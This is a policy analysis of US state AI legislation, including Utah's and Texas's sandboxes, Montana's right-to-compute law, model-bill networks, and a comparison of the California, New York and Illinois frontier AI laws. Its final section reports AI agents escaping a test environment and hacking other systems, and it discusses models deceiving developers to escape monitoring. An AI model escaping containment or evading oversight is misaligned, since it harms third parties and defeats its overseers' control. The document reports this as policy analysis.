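Governor Greg Abbott signed the law in June 2025 while Congress was considering its moratorium on state AI laws. In his signing message, printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he instructed state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law blocked such rules.

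### Utah's office and its agreements

Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024, two months before Colorado's act became law. It requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in some dealings with consumers, and it stops them from escaping consumer protection law by blaming the AI. More unusually, it created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory". The office picks an area to study, such as mental health, and works with companies, universities and regulators to decide what rules that area needs.

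A company that fears its product would break existing rules can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The state may then waive a rule for a limited time, reduce fines or give the company time to fix violations. The agreement must specify how many users the company may serve, where it may operate and what safeguards it must have, according to FindLaw's text of the statute. Every rule the agreement does not waive still applies, and the office can remove a participant at any time for any reason.

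The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health app that schools could offer to teenagers. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports later agreements with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing dental conditions, and Doctronic, for prescription refills. In 2026 the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* added "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how an existing law applies to a company's AI without waiving it.

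Texas borrowed from Utah. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* describes Texas's new AI advisory council as one of two TRAIGA provisions that mirror Utah's act. TRAIGA also creates a sandbox, a programme in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months without the licences they would normally need. Participants report to the state every quarter, and the state cannot waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions for them. In 2025, Delaware's legislature told its AI commission to develop a sandbox for AI agents. These programmes have spread in part because they cost businesses nothing, so adopting one is weak evidence that a state would accept duties on AI developers.

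### The right to compute

Montana went further than Utah or Texas in limiting regulation. The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, requires government actions that restrict people's lawful private use of computing resources and infringe on their property and free speech rights to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to the strict scrutiny that California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws failed. An ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature, so the test mainly constrains state agencies, cities and counties.

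The act does contain one safety duty, which requires anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The bill's title originally mentioned shutdown capabilities too, but legislators struck those words. The duty carries no penalty and applies only to AI that influences a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. That term and the act's list of exempt technologies, from calculators to spell-checkers, closely match Colorado's 2024 act, so text reuse can link two laws with nearly opposite aims.

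The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier strengthened Montana's privacy bill. He told Pluribus News (*Montana emerges as tech policy leader*) that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that Montana "went the opposite way of most states".

A model bill essentially identical to Montana's law soon appeared, but it had little early success. New Hampshire would have become the second state with a right-to-compute law if its version had passed, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. The bill went to interim study in May 2026 and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. An Idaho bill failed in committee, and legislators introduced versions in Ohio and South Dakota, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*.

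### The argument over light-touch laws

Supporters of a light touch argue that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Hodan Omaar of ITIF told Meyer that the first Texas bill would "effectively add a third layer of regulation" on top of federal and state discrimination law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed Capriglione's rewrite as a "sensible course correction" but thought even the final law was excessive.

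Some companies also think a cooperative regulator will learn more than a strict one. At the launch of Utah's laboratory in 2024, one company working on mental health told TechBuzz News (2024) that telling the state more would give it a "better opportunity" to "shape policy" rather than lead to more restrictions. This cooperation helps regulators who need information, but it also gives the companies under study a large say in the rules that follow.

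Opponents answer that the resulting laws do very little. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) calls the final TRAIGA "a retreat from robust regulation" and a victory for industry groups. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University said the March rewrite offered "a far more minimalist approach to AI safety and AI regulation". But the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the bill "an important first step" and urged Abbott to sign it.

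Existing discrimination law applies to AI, but a rejected applicant can hardly use it without knowing that software made the decision or what data it relied on. Colorado's 2026 replacement law gives applicants that information, and Texas's TRAIGA does not. Colorado's law therefore answers the objection about a third layer of regulation better than TRAIGA does, because it helps people use the protections they already have.

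### Whether these laws compete with frontier laws

The general AI laws and the frontier laws mostly regulate different things. TRAIGA regulates uses of AI, "not the power of the models themselves", as Ferraro and Saber put it. If a terrorist used a company's model to help build a weapon, TRAIGA would not make the developer liable, because it excuses a defendant when someone else misuses the system. The attorney general also cannot seek penalties over a system that no one has deployed, whereas California's SB 53 requires reports on catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. Texas could pass a copy of SB 53 without repealing anything. Its legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so its next chance to do so comes in January 2027.

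Legislators who have just passed a broad AI law may still consider the subject finished and give frontier rules less attention, as McMahon-Howard suggested happened after weak rape law reforms. The evidence from AI is thin, and not all of it supports this. Utah's legislature considered a frontier bill, HB 286, in 2026, but the bill did not pass.

Right-to-compute laws compete more directly with frontier rules. Publishing a safety framework does not obviously restrict anyone's use of a computer, so a copy of SB 53 would probably survive Montana's test. A requirement for independent reviews that could delay a model's release would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, and a developer could argue that publishing frameworks was a less restrictive way to protect the public.

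Colorado's retreat is only a limited warning for frontier laws. The 2024 act imposed compliance costs on organisations in every legislator's district, including hospitals, school districts and small businesses, which gave them a reason to ask for changes. A law limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue creates fewer opponents. But Colorado also shows that a long gap between signing a law and enforcing it gives opponents time to weaken it before anyone has seen it work. SB 53 left much less time for that, because it took effect in January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it.

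## Legislator networks and organisations that supply model bills

Many state legislators work part-time with few staff, yet passing a law takes wording, research, witnesses and answers to objections. A bill is much easier to pass when an organisation supplies all of these than when the legislator has to start from scratch. Virginia's privacy law, for example, began when an Amazon lobbyist gave the text to its sponsor. On frontier AI, some suppliers want stricter rules and others want milder ones, so the strictness of a smaller state's bill can depend on whose draft the legislator uses.

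### What ALEC offers legislators

The best-studied supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973 to bring companies together with state legislators. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that about 2,000 legislators, most of them Republicans, paid $50 a year to belong, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. Both sit on task forces that draft model bills, and ALEC circulates the drafts its board approves. ALEC's policy director acknowledged that companies, lawyers and other outsiders write most of the model bills. The New York Times found from meeting minutes that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators present preferred.

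Private prison companies worked through ALEC on "three strikes" bills, and gun and ammunition distributors used it to promote stand-your-ground laws. When cities began requiring paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC on a model bill that let states override those requirements.

ALEC offers legislators support as well as model bills. In the early 1990s it answered between 100 and 200 research requests a month, often within hours. It provides expert witnesses for hearings, and its corporate members often pay for legislators' travel to its conferences, which offer subsidised childcare. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a young legislator he would take ideas home from these meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

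Hertel-Fernandez draws on Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's theory of lobbying, in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them and spend little effort converting opponents. On this view, ALEC gains most from conservative legislators with no staff, who want what it offers and could not produce it alone.

### How much copying the studies found

Hertel-Fernandez tested the theory using a leaked ALEC list of 231 state laws from 1995 that were based on its drafts, and a survey of legislators from the same year. The median state had passed three of these laws, and Virginia had passed the most, with 21. The statistical model predicts 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the largest share.

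A legislature's resources mattered more in conservative states. In the most conservative state, the model predicts eleven more ALEC laws with the least professional legislature than with the most professional one. In the most liberal state, the gap is three, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A shortage of staff therefore seems to have made legislators more dependent on groups that shared their ideology, but not much more open to influence from groups that opposed it.

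The list has weaknesses as evidence because ALEC compiled it and had reason to claim credit, and it covers a single year. Professional legislatures also take up ALEC's bills. Legislators introduced the most in Illinois (52) and California (41). California enacted hardly any of them, but Illinois enacted eleven.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later looked for copied text by digitising nearly 1,000 leaked proposals and comparing them with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, asked whether states were copying each other or a common supplier. They found that many bills closely copied drafts by interest groups from across the political spectrum. They argue that this undermines the idea of states as laboratories, since states that take their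 text from the same lobby are hardly running separate experiments.

The largest search was "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The reporters used a computer to compare model bills with nearly a million bills. They found 10,000 that legislators had copied almost whole over eight years, 2,100 of which became law, according to Route Fifty. They counted only bills that scored at least 80 out of 100 for text shared with a model, and estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies too, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

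The count could still include some innocent matches. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states, and that most opioid bills use a standard definition. But the interviews suggest that many legislators don't know who wrote the bills they sponsor. A quarter of the officials the reporters interviewed could not recall where their bill came from, and several had signed on without realising that a special interest had written it.

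### The multistate working group on AI

The main legislator network on AI, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, began with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, who told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he planned to convene colleagues from other states. More than 60 joined at first, and by October 2024 the group had over 200 members from at least 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, which organised it, described itself as a neutral facilitator. Some sessions included outside experts, and others were only for legislators and their staff. The bipartisan steering committee included Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI act, and Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the Texas act.

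Members met on regular video calls and agreed on core requirements drawn from the Colorado and Connecticut bills of 2024, according to MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). They did not write one bill and distribute it, as ALEC does. In a December 2024 open letter published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, 62 legislators from 32 states promised draft models by early January. They added that a model by some members would not imply that the others endorsed it. The following month the group held a hearing on three pieces of legislation.

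The group also heard from people who wanted stricter bills, including EPIC, which urged members to let individuals sue and to write broad definitions without loopholes. Meanwhile, industry tentatively supported the bills but resisted their accountability measures (Fortune, 2024).

Dean Ball, who had criticised the first Texas bill, blamed the network for how fast such bills were appearing. His *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* (2025) noted that the sponsors in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas all sat on its steering committee. His *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025) argued that the Forum's role was largely to bring European technology rules to American legislatures. Virginia's bill, for example, used nearly the same words as the European Union's act to exempt four kinds of system, including AI that performs "a narrow procedural task".

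The Forum replied on 25 February 2025 that it did not work to import European regulation and had played no part in the Texas bill. Capriglione had written the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Forum also said that no government grants had funded the working group and that over 90 percent of the Forum's funding came from the private sector. But its own report on state AI bills describes direct engagement with policymakers on "numerous proposals".

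With that reply, the Forum announced that it would stop supporting the group. Republican pressure continued in April, when Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a letter that the Forum had refused to name members outside the steering committee, and demanded records of its work with them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Federal politicians therefore don't need to pass a law to make it harder for states to coordinate.

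That September, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of its State AI Policy Forum. Kshirsagar's *The State AI Policy Forum* (2025) describes the forum as a place for "knowledge building rather than outcomes", so it is less likely to produce a common bill. Maroney now co-chairs an AI working group in Connecticut's legislature, which first met around the start of September 2026, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

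The network's record does not support the idea that organising legislators gives control over what they pass. Technology companies helped fund the Forum, yet legislators in the network produced bills that business groups fought. Ball stressed that funding but did not allege that the companies supported the bills. The bills also differed enough that Ball expected a patchwork of rules despite their shared framework. Within months of signing the 2024 letter, Capriglione sponsored the final Texas act and Daniel Zolnikov sponsored Montana's right-to-compute law, both of them light-touch laws.

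### NCSL and ALEC's drafts on AI

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators of both parties, has its own AI task force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces Colorado's 2024 act to a working group of nearly 30 states under NCSL's auspices. This group resembles the one the Forum says it convened. The two bodies overlapped, as the Forum presented NCSL's task force with slides surveying about 112 AI bills from some 33 states.

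ALEC finished its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024. The act offers companies regulatory mitigation agreements, as another Cato Institute article explains. Utah had enacted similar agreements five months earlier, so the same term in a third state's law could have come from either Utah or ALEC.

### The groups behind the frontier bills

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it and campaign for it. Senator Scott Wiener was the author of SB 53. The sponsors were the youth-led advocacy group Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September. Thomas Woodside, who co-founded the Secure AI Project, was a lead advocate for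 the bill. Many of its provisions came from the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, rather than from the sponsors.

The committee listed 56 supporters, although Encode appears under three versions of its name. The supporters included unions, parents' groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic. Five business groups opposed the bill, and four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

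The sponsors supplied much of the bill's structure, but opponents influenced the text more than that count suggests. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators made the bill less demanding by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

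MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* (2025) reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores had set out to revive some of SB 1047's ideas. Bores had signed the multistate group's letter a month earlier, but that letter concerned privacy, consequential decisions and human oversight, and did not propose rules on catastrophic risk.

Sarah Lightner, a Republican in Michigan's House, introduced a frontier AI bill in June 2025. The Transparency Coalition's *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* found many similarities between it and New York's RAISE Act, which was still awaiting the governor's signature. Ideas about regulating frontier AI were therefore passing between legislatures, and across party lines, before any state had enacted a law on it.

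OpenAI lobbied mainly governors. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) that the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed over work on SB 53, says the company pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align New York's law closely with California's. Newsom's office denies that any one party had outsized influence. If Lehane and Calvin are right, the two laws are similar partly because the same company lobbied both governors.

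Safety groups have far fewer people than the industry. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. It identifies just two organisations focused on extreme risks with staff working on state policy there, though it leaves out the Secure AI Project. Groups with so few staff in California will struggle to offer drafts, witnesses and quick research in the other 49 states. The Transparency Coalition, which has a broader agenda, was working with legislators on 11 bills in six states in February 2025.

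### Campaign money and joint letters

Companies and their executives also fund election campaigns, which ALEC generally does not do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Politico reported that the network had spent well over $1 million to defeat the lead sponsor of New York's law in a race for Congress. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for California's legislature.

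Spending against Bores could discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring strict bills, even if the money changes few votes. This effect may have weakened after the November 2026 midterms. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, although AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races.

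In June 2025, 260 legislators from all fifty states wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Such a letter is much easier to agree on than a bill, because supporters of Utah's approach and of California's both lose if Congress bars states from legislating. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many states would pass a frontier law.

### Expertise or interested drafting

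Outside drafters can give a weak legislature expertise it lacks. Few states employ anyone who could define a frontier model or say which safety incidents a developer should report. James Sanders, a New York senator, defended copying bills, telling reporters from the Center for Public Integrity that legislators "should not spend all of our time creating the wheel". Groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project arguably fill the same gap for frontier AI that ALEC fills for tax or insurance.

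The objection to model bills is that legislators who need outside help to write a bill also need it to spot the bill's flaws. ALEC's corporate members had a say over its drafts and often stood to profit from them, as private prison companies did from longer sentences. Safety groups have a less obvious financial stake, since SB 53 does not require anyone to hire them. But their view of which AI risks matter most is contested, and a part-time legislature is no better able to question their estimates than it is to question an insurer's.

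Their allies can have commercial interests too. Anthropic told the California committee that the bill would formalise what it and many rivals already did, and that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but if Anthropic is right, the law would also cost it little while stopping competitors from saving money by spending less on safety.

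California guarded against these problems better than most states could. Its committee staff named the sponsors, printed both sides' arguments and listed the changes, so legislators knew who was behind each bill. ALEC does not publish a list of its corporate members, the multistate group kept most of its members' names private, and participants in Princeton's forum may not say who expressed which view. Secrecy may help legislators speak frankly, but it makes a bill's origin harder to trace, whichever side supplied it.

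A state that copies SB 53 would get a text that experts on both sides had already argued over, which is safer than taking a first draft from a single group. It would also inherit the concessions California made to the bill's opponents, including the removal of the audit requirement, even if those opponents had no influence in the copying state. Legislators with few staff might not know that the bill had once required audits. Illinois, whose legislature is better staffed than most, required audits in 2026, and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

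## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois compared

New York and Illinois both based their frontier AI laws on the text of California's SB 53, so the three laws use the same definitions and impose most of the same duties. They differ mainly in how quickly a company must report an accident, whether an outsider must check its conduct, and how large the penalty is for a second violation. A developer that operates in all three states must meet the strictest version of each requirement.

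### How SB 53 grew out of a vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably severe damage, and would have required yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the law that Newsom signed a year later.

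The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's expert working group finished in June 2025, came between the two. Singer and colleagues trace the phrase "trust but verify" to it. Under this approach, companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check their claims. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a passage in which the group treats both transparency and "independent risk assessment" as essential.

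On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill that drew on the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Legislators later dropped the audits planned for 2030. They also narrowed the whistleblower rules in late amendments, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The enacted rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

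SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The company must then follow its framework and can be fined up to $1 million if it does not. The law does not set the thresholds or require a company to hold back a model that crosses one. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law itself does not require it.

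### What New York gave up and what it kept

New York's RAISE Act started closer to SB 1047. Its author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted developers to write a safety plan, have a third party audit it, protect employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The legislature removed the audit and whistleblower requirements before it passed the bill in June 2025, so the later alignment with California did not cause either change. MultiState reports that Bores's office thought state labour law already covered most of the whistleblower conduct.

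The bill that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still required much more than disclosure. Developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and could not deploy a model that would create such a risk. A court might therefore have had to decide whether a company's safeguards were appropriate, regardless of what the company had promised.

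In the second week of December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the legislature a version of the bill that replaced its entire text with wording from SB 53. Legislators could accept it or risk a veto. They negotiated some of their provisions back in, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes as a separate act. She signed that act on 27 March 2026.

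The alignment with California removed:

- the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the duty to have safeguards against that risk;
- a test of size based on spending, under which the law covered any developer that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models;
- coverage of distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger model;
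- a broad definition of a safety incident, which included the theft of a model's weights or a serious failure of its controls, if the event was evidence of increased risk;
- the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- the attorney general's power under the act to ask a court to order changes, rather than only to seek fines;
- fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

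The change from a spending test to a revenue test matters because a start-up can train a very capable model on investors' money before it has many customers. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that the old test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, where developers' revenue tends to be lower.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has happened. The amended law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department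 of Financial Services and pay its running costs. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation, a way of tightening the law that California lacks.

Some of California's wording was stricter than what it replaced. The harm threshold fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and even smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model.

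### Who pressed for the change

The trade groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against RAISE in the legislature and then urged Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). By December, AI companies and start-ups were asking for a bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Julie Samuels, head of the industry association Tech:NYC, argued that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard" (Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025)).

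People on both sides of the bill raised money for Hochul. Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her, Dayen writes in The American Prospect. That same week, the super PAC network Leading the Future launched its first advertisement against Bores. Bores had also held a fundraiser, which brought Hochul's campaign $250,000, Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul's office said that donations have no effect on government decisions.

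Hochul's explanation was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is partly fair, since "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" leave judges a lot of room for interpretation, but it does not explain why the fines had to fall by nine-tenths. Lobbying doesn't explain every change either. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's, but Hochul's draft removed it.

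### The three laws clause by clause

The table gives New York's law as amended.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | How it "handles" the same ten, "in detail" | As in California |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
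| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff; anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Safety staff; anonymous internal channel |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
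| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; new office receives reports and can fine companies that fail to register | Attorney general; state emergency management agency receives reports and can fine companies that fail to register |
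| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws also let a company comply with the incident rules by meeting a federal standard that the state has judged equivalent, and Illinois extends this to its whole act.

### Illinois copied from both states

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar. The Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its list of ten framework subjects almost word for word, and its whistleblower section closely follows California's. The 72-hour deadline, the registration scheme and the higher fine for repeat violations come from New York. A text-alignment program that compared SB 315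 only with California's SB 53 would find a lot of shared text but miss the provisions taken from New York.

Illinois did not always take the stricter version. It kept California's looser term "approaches", left out the words "in detail", and did not adopt New York's power to add reporting requirements by rule. It also omitted SB 53's provisions that help whistleblowers in court, such as letting them recover legal fees and making the company prove that it would have acted the same way without the whistleblowing. The Illinois act requires companies to publish a framework only from 2028, two years after California's duty began.

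The audit is the main addition. From January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, though the company can forbid taking notes or removing documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The statute entitles state officials only to a redacted copy as well.

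Suppose a company promises in its framework to test how much each model could help someone make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above 80 on the company's own scale. The auditor would check for evidence that the company ran the test and kept to the limit. If a model scored 75 and the company released it, the company would have complied. Judging whether 80 was a sensible limit would take an independent evaluation, which none of the three laws requires.

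California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the reporting employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts this channel as a second Illinois addition.

The rules have therefore become stricter from one law to the next, but not on every point. New York was stricter than California on deadlines, detail, registration and repeat fines, but had no whistleblower section. Illinois restored that section and added audits, but relaxed some of New York's stricter rules. Every addition so far has concerned reporting or checking. No state has brought back a duty like the one in RAISE as first passed, which barred developers from releasing models that were too dangerous.

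### Bills that have not become law

Other legislatures have drawn on the same family of texts without enacting anything:

| Bill | What it drew on or proposed | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Lightner's 2025 bill | Close to RAISE as New York's legislature passed it | Not law |
| Massachusetts, S.2630 | Near copy of SB 53 | Not law; a stricter Senate proposal is still in negotiation |
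| Utah, HB 286 | A frontier bill in a Republican state | Did not pass |

Illinois also had a separate AI safety bill, HB 3506. Its opening finding on the benefits of AI is nearly identical to one in SB 53, with "Illinoisans" in place of "Californians". The sentence in both probably came from SB 1047, which suggests that other states can copy text even from a vetoed bill.

The Michigan bill shows that it matters which text a state copies. A state that copied New York's RAISE Act in the summer of 2025 would have adopted a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but one that copies the current New York law will mostly adopt California's disclosure rules.

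### What a second and a third law add

Making separate versions for different states is clearly too expensive for safety frameworks, although that is doubtful for cars. A company trains a model once, guards one set of weights and posts its framework on a public website, so running a separate, weaker safety programme for Texans would cost more than running one for everyone. SB 53 also has no clause limiting it to models used in California, whereas New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

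Lapowsky's article concludes that copying SB 53 in New York is "largely redundant". People in other states can already read the frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish, whereas Virginia's privacy law gives rights only to Virginians. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first draft and vetoing the bill.

Documents published under one state's law can be read in every state, but some of what the laws require is never published. Summaries of risks from internal use go confidentially to a state office, and all three laws exempt them from public records requests. If New York had no law, its officials would see these summaries only if California chose to share them. Whistleblower rules are also local, since state employment law mostly protects people who work in the state.

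A second enforcer also matters when the first does not act. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and that office may be short of staff or reluctant to sue a large local employer. Once all three laws are fully in force, each state's attorney general can sue over the same broken promise, so a company would avoid a suit only if all three declined to bring one.

The extra penalties are small. One breach of a framework could cost a first offender $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all. A repeat offender could pay $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states, or $7 million in all. That is 1.4 percent of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large, and less than the $10 million New York could have sought for a first violation under RAISE as passed.

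Deadlines work differently because the shortest one governs. From January 2027, a company that has reported an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting until day 15 to report it to California. New York's stricter deadline could therefore speed up reporting in California, reversing the usual direction of the California effect. The Illinois audit would reach even further because the auditor checks the single framework a company uses in every state, and the company must publish the report.

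The New York and Illinois laws would also remain in force if California lost its own, because the state AI laws don't all rest on one federal waiver, as state car emissions standards do. If California's legislature weakened SB 53, as Colorado's weakened its 2024 act, companies would still have to publish a framework under the New York and Illinois laws, and Californians could still read it. If the Ninth Circuit ruled that SB 53 unlawfully compels speech, its ruling would not bind the federal courts that cover the other two states. But having laws in several states doesn't protect any of them from federal preemption.

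By this reasoning, if a fourth state copied SB 53, it would add another enforcer and some backup for the existing laws, but hardly any new information for the public. A new clause in a single state could do more than several copies, provided the companies won't leave that state's market.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but there is still little public evidence of how well companies follow it. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incident reports until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

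The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against a model going rogue when the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated the new model as high risk in cybersecurity, but the Midas Project saw no sign of the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating alone did not require them. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

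The dispute illustrates what SB 53 can and can't do. The law lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a company ignores its own framework, which would otherwise have led only to bad publicity and perhaps a complaint about misleading consumers. But the company writes the text that the attorney general enforces, and vague promises are harder to break. New York's requirement for detail might help if its new office insists on it.

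SB 53 faced a more serious test when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report. The law did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener said that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

A hack can fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model broke into another company's servers and did $20 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have nothing to report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the scale in the definition of that risk, more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can count without causing harm, but only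 if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois copied the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline applies to the same narrow set of events. RAISE as first passed would probably have covered the imaginary hack, because it counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this was evidence of increased risk of critical harm. New York's legislators got the deadline restored in negotiations, but the final definition excludes most of the incidents it would have applied to.

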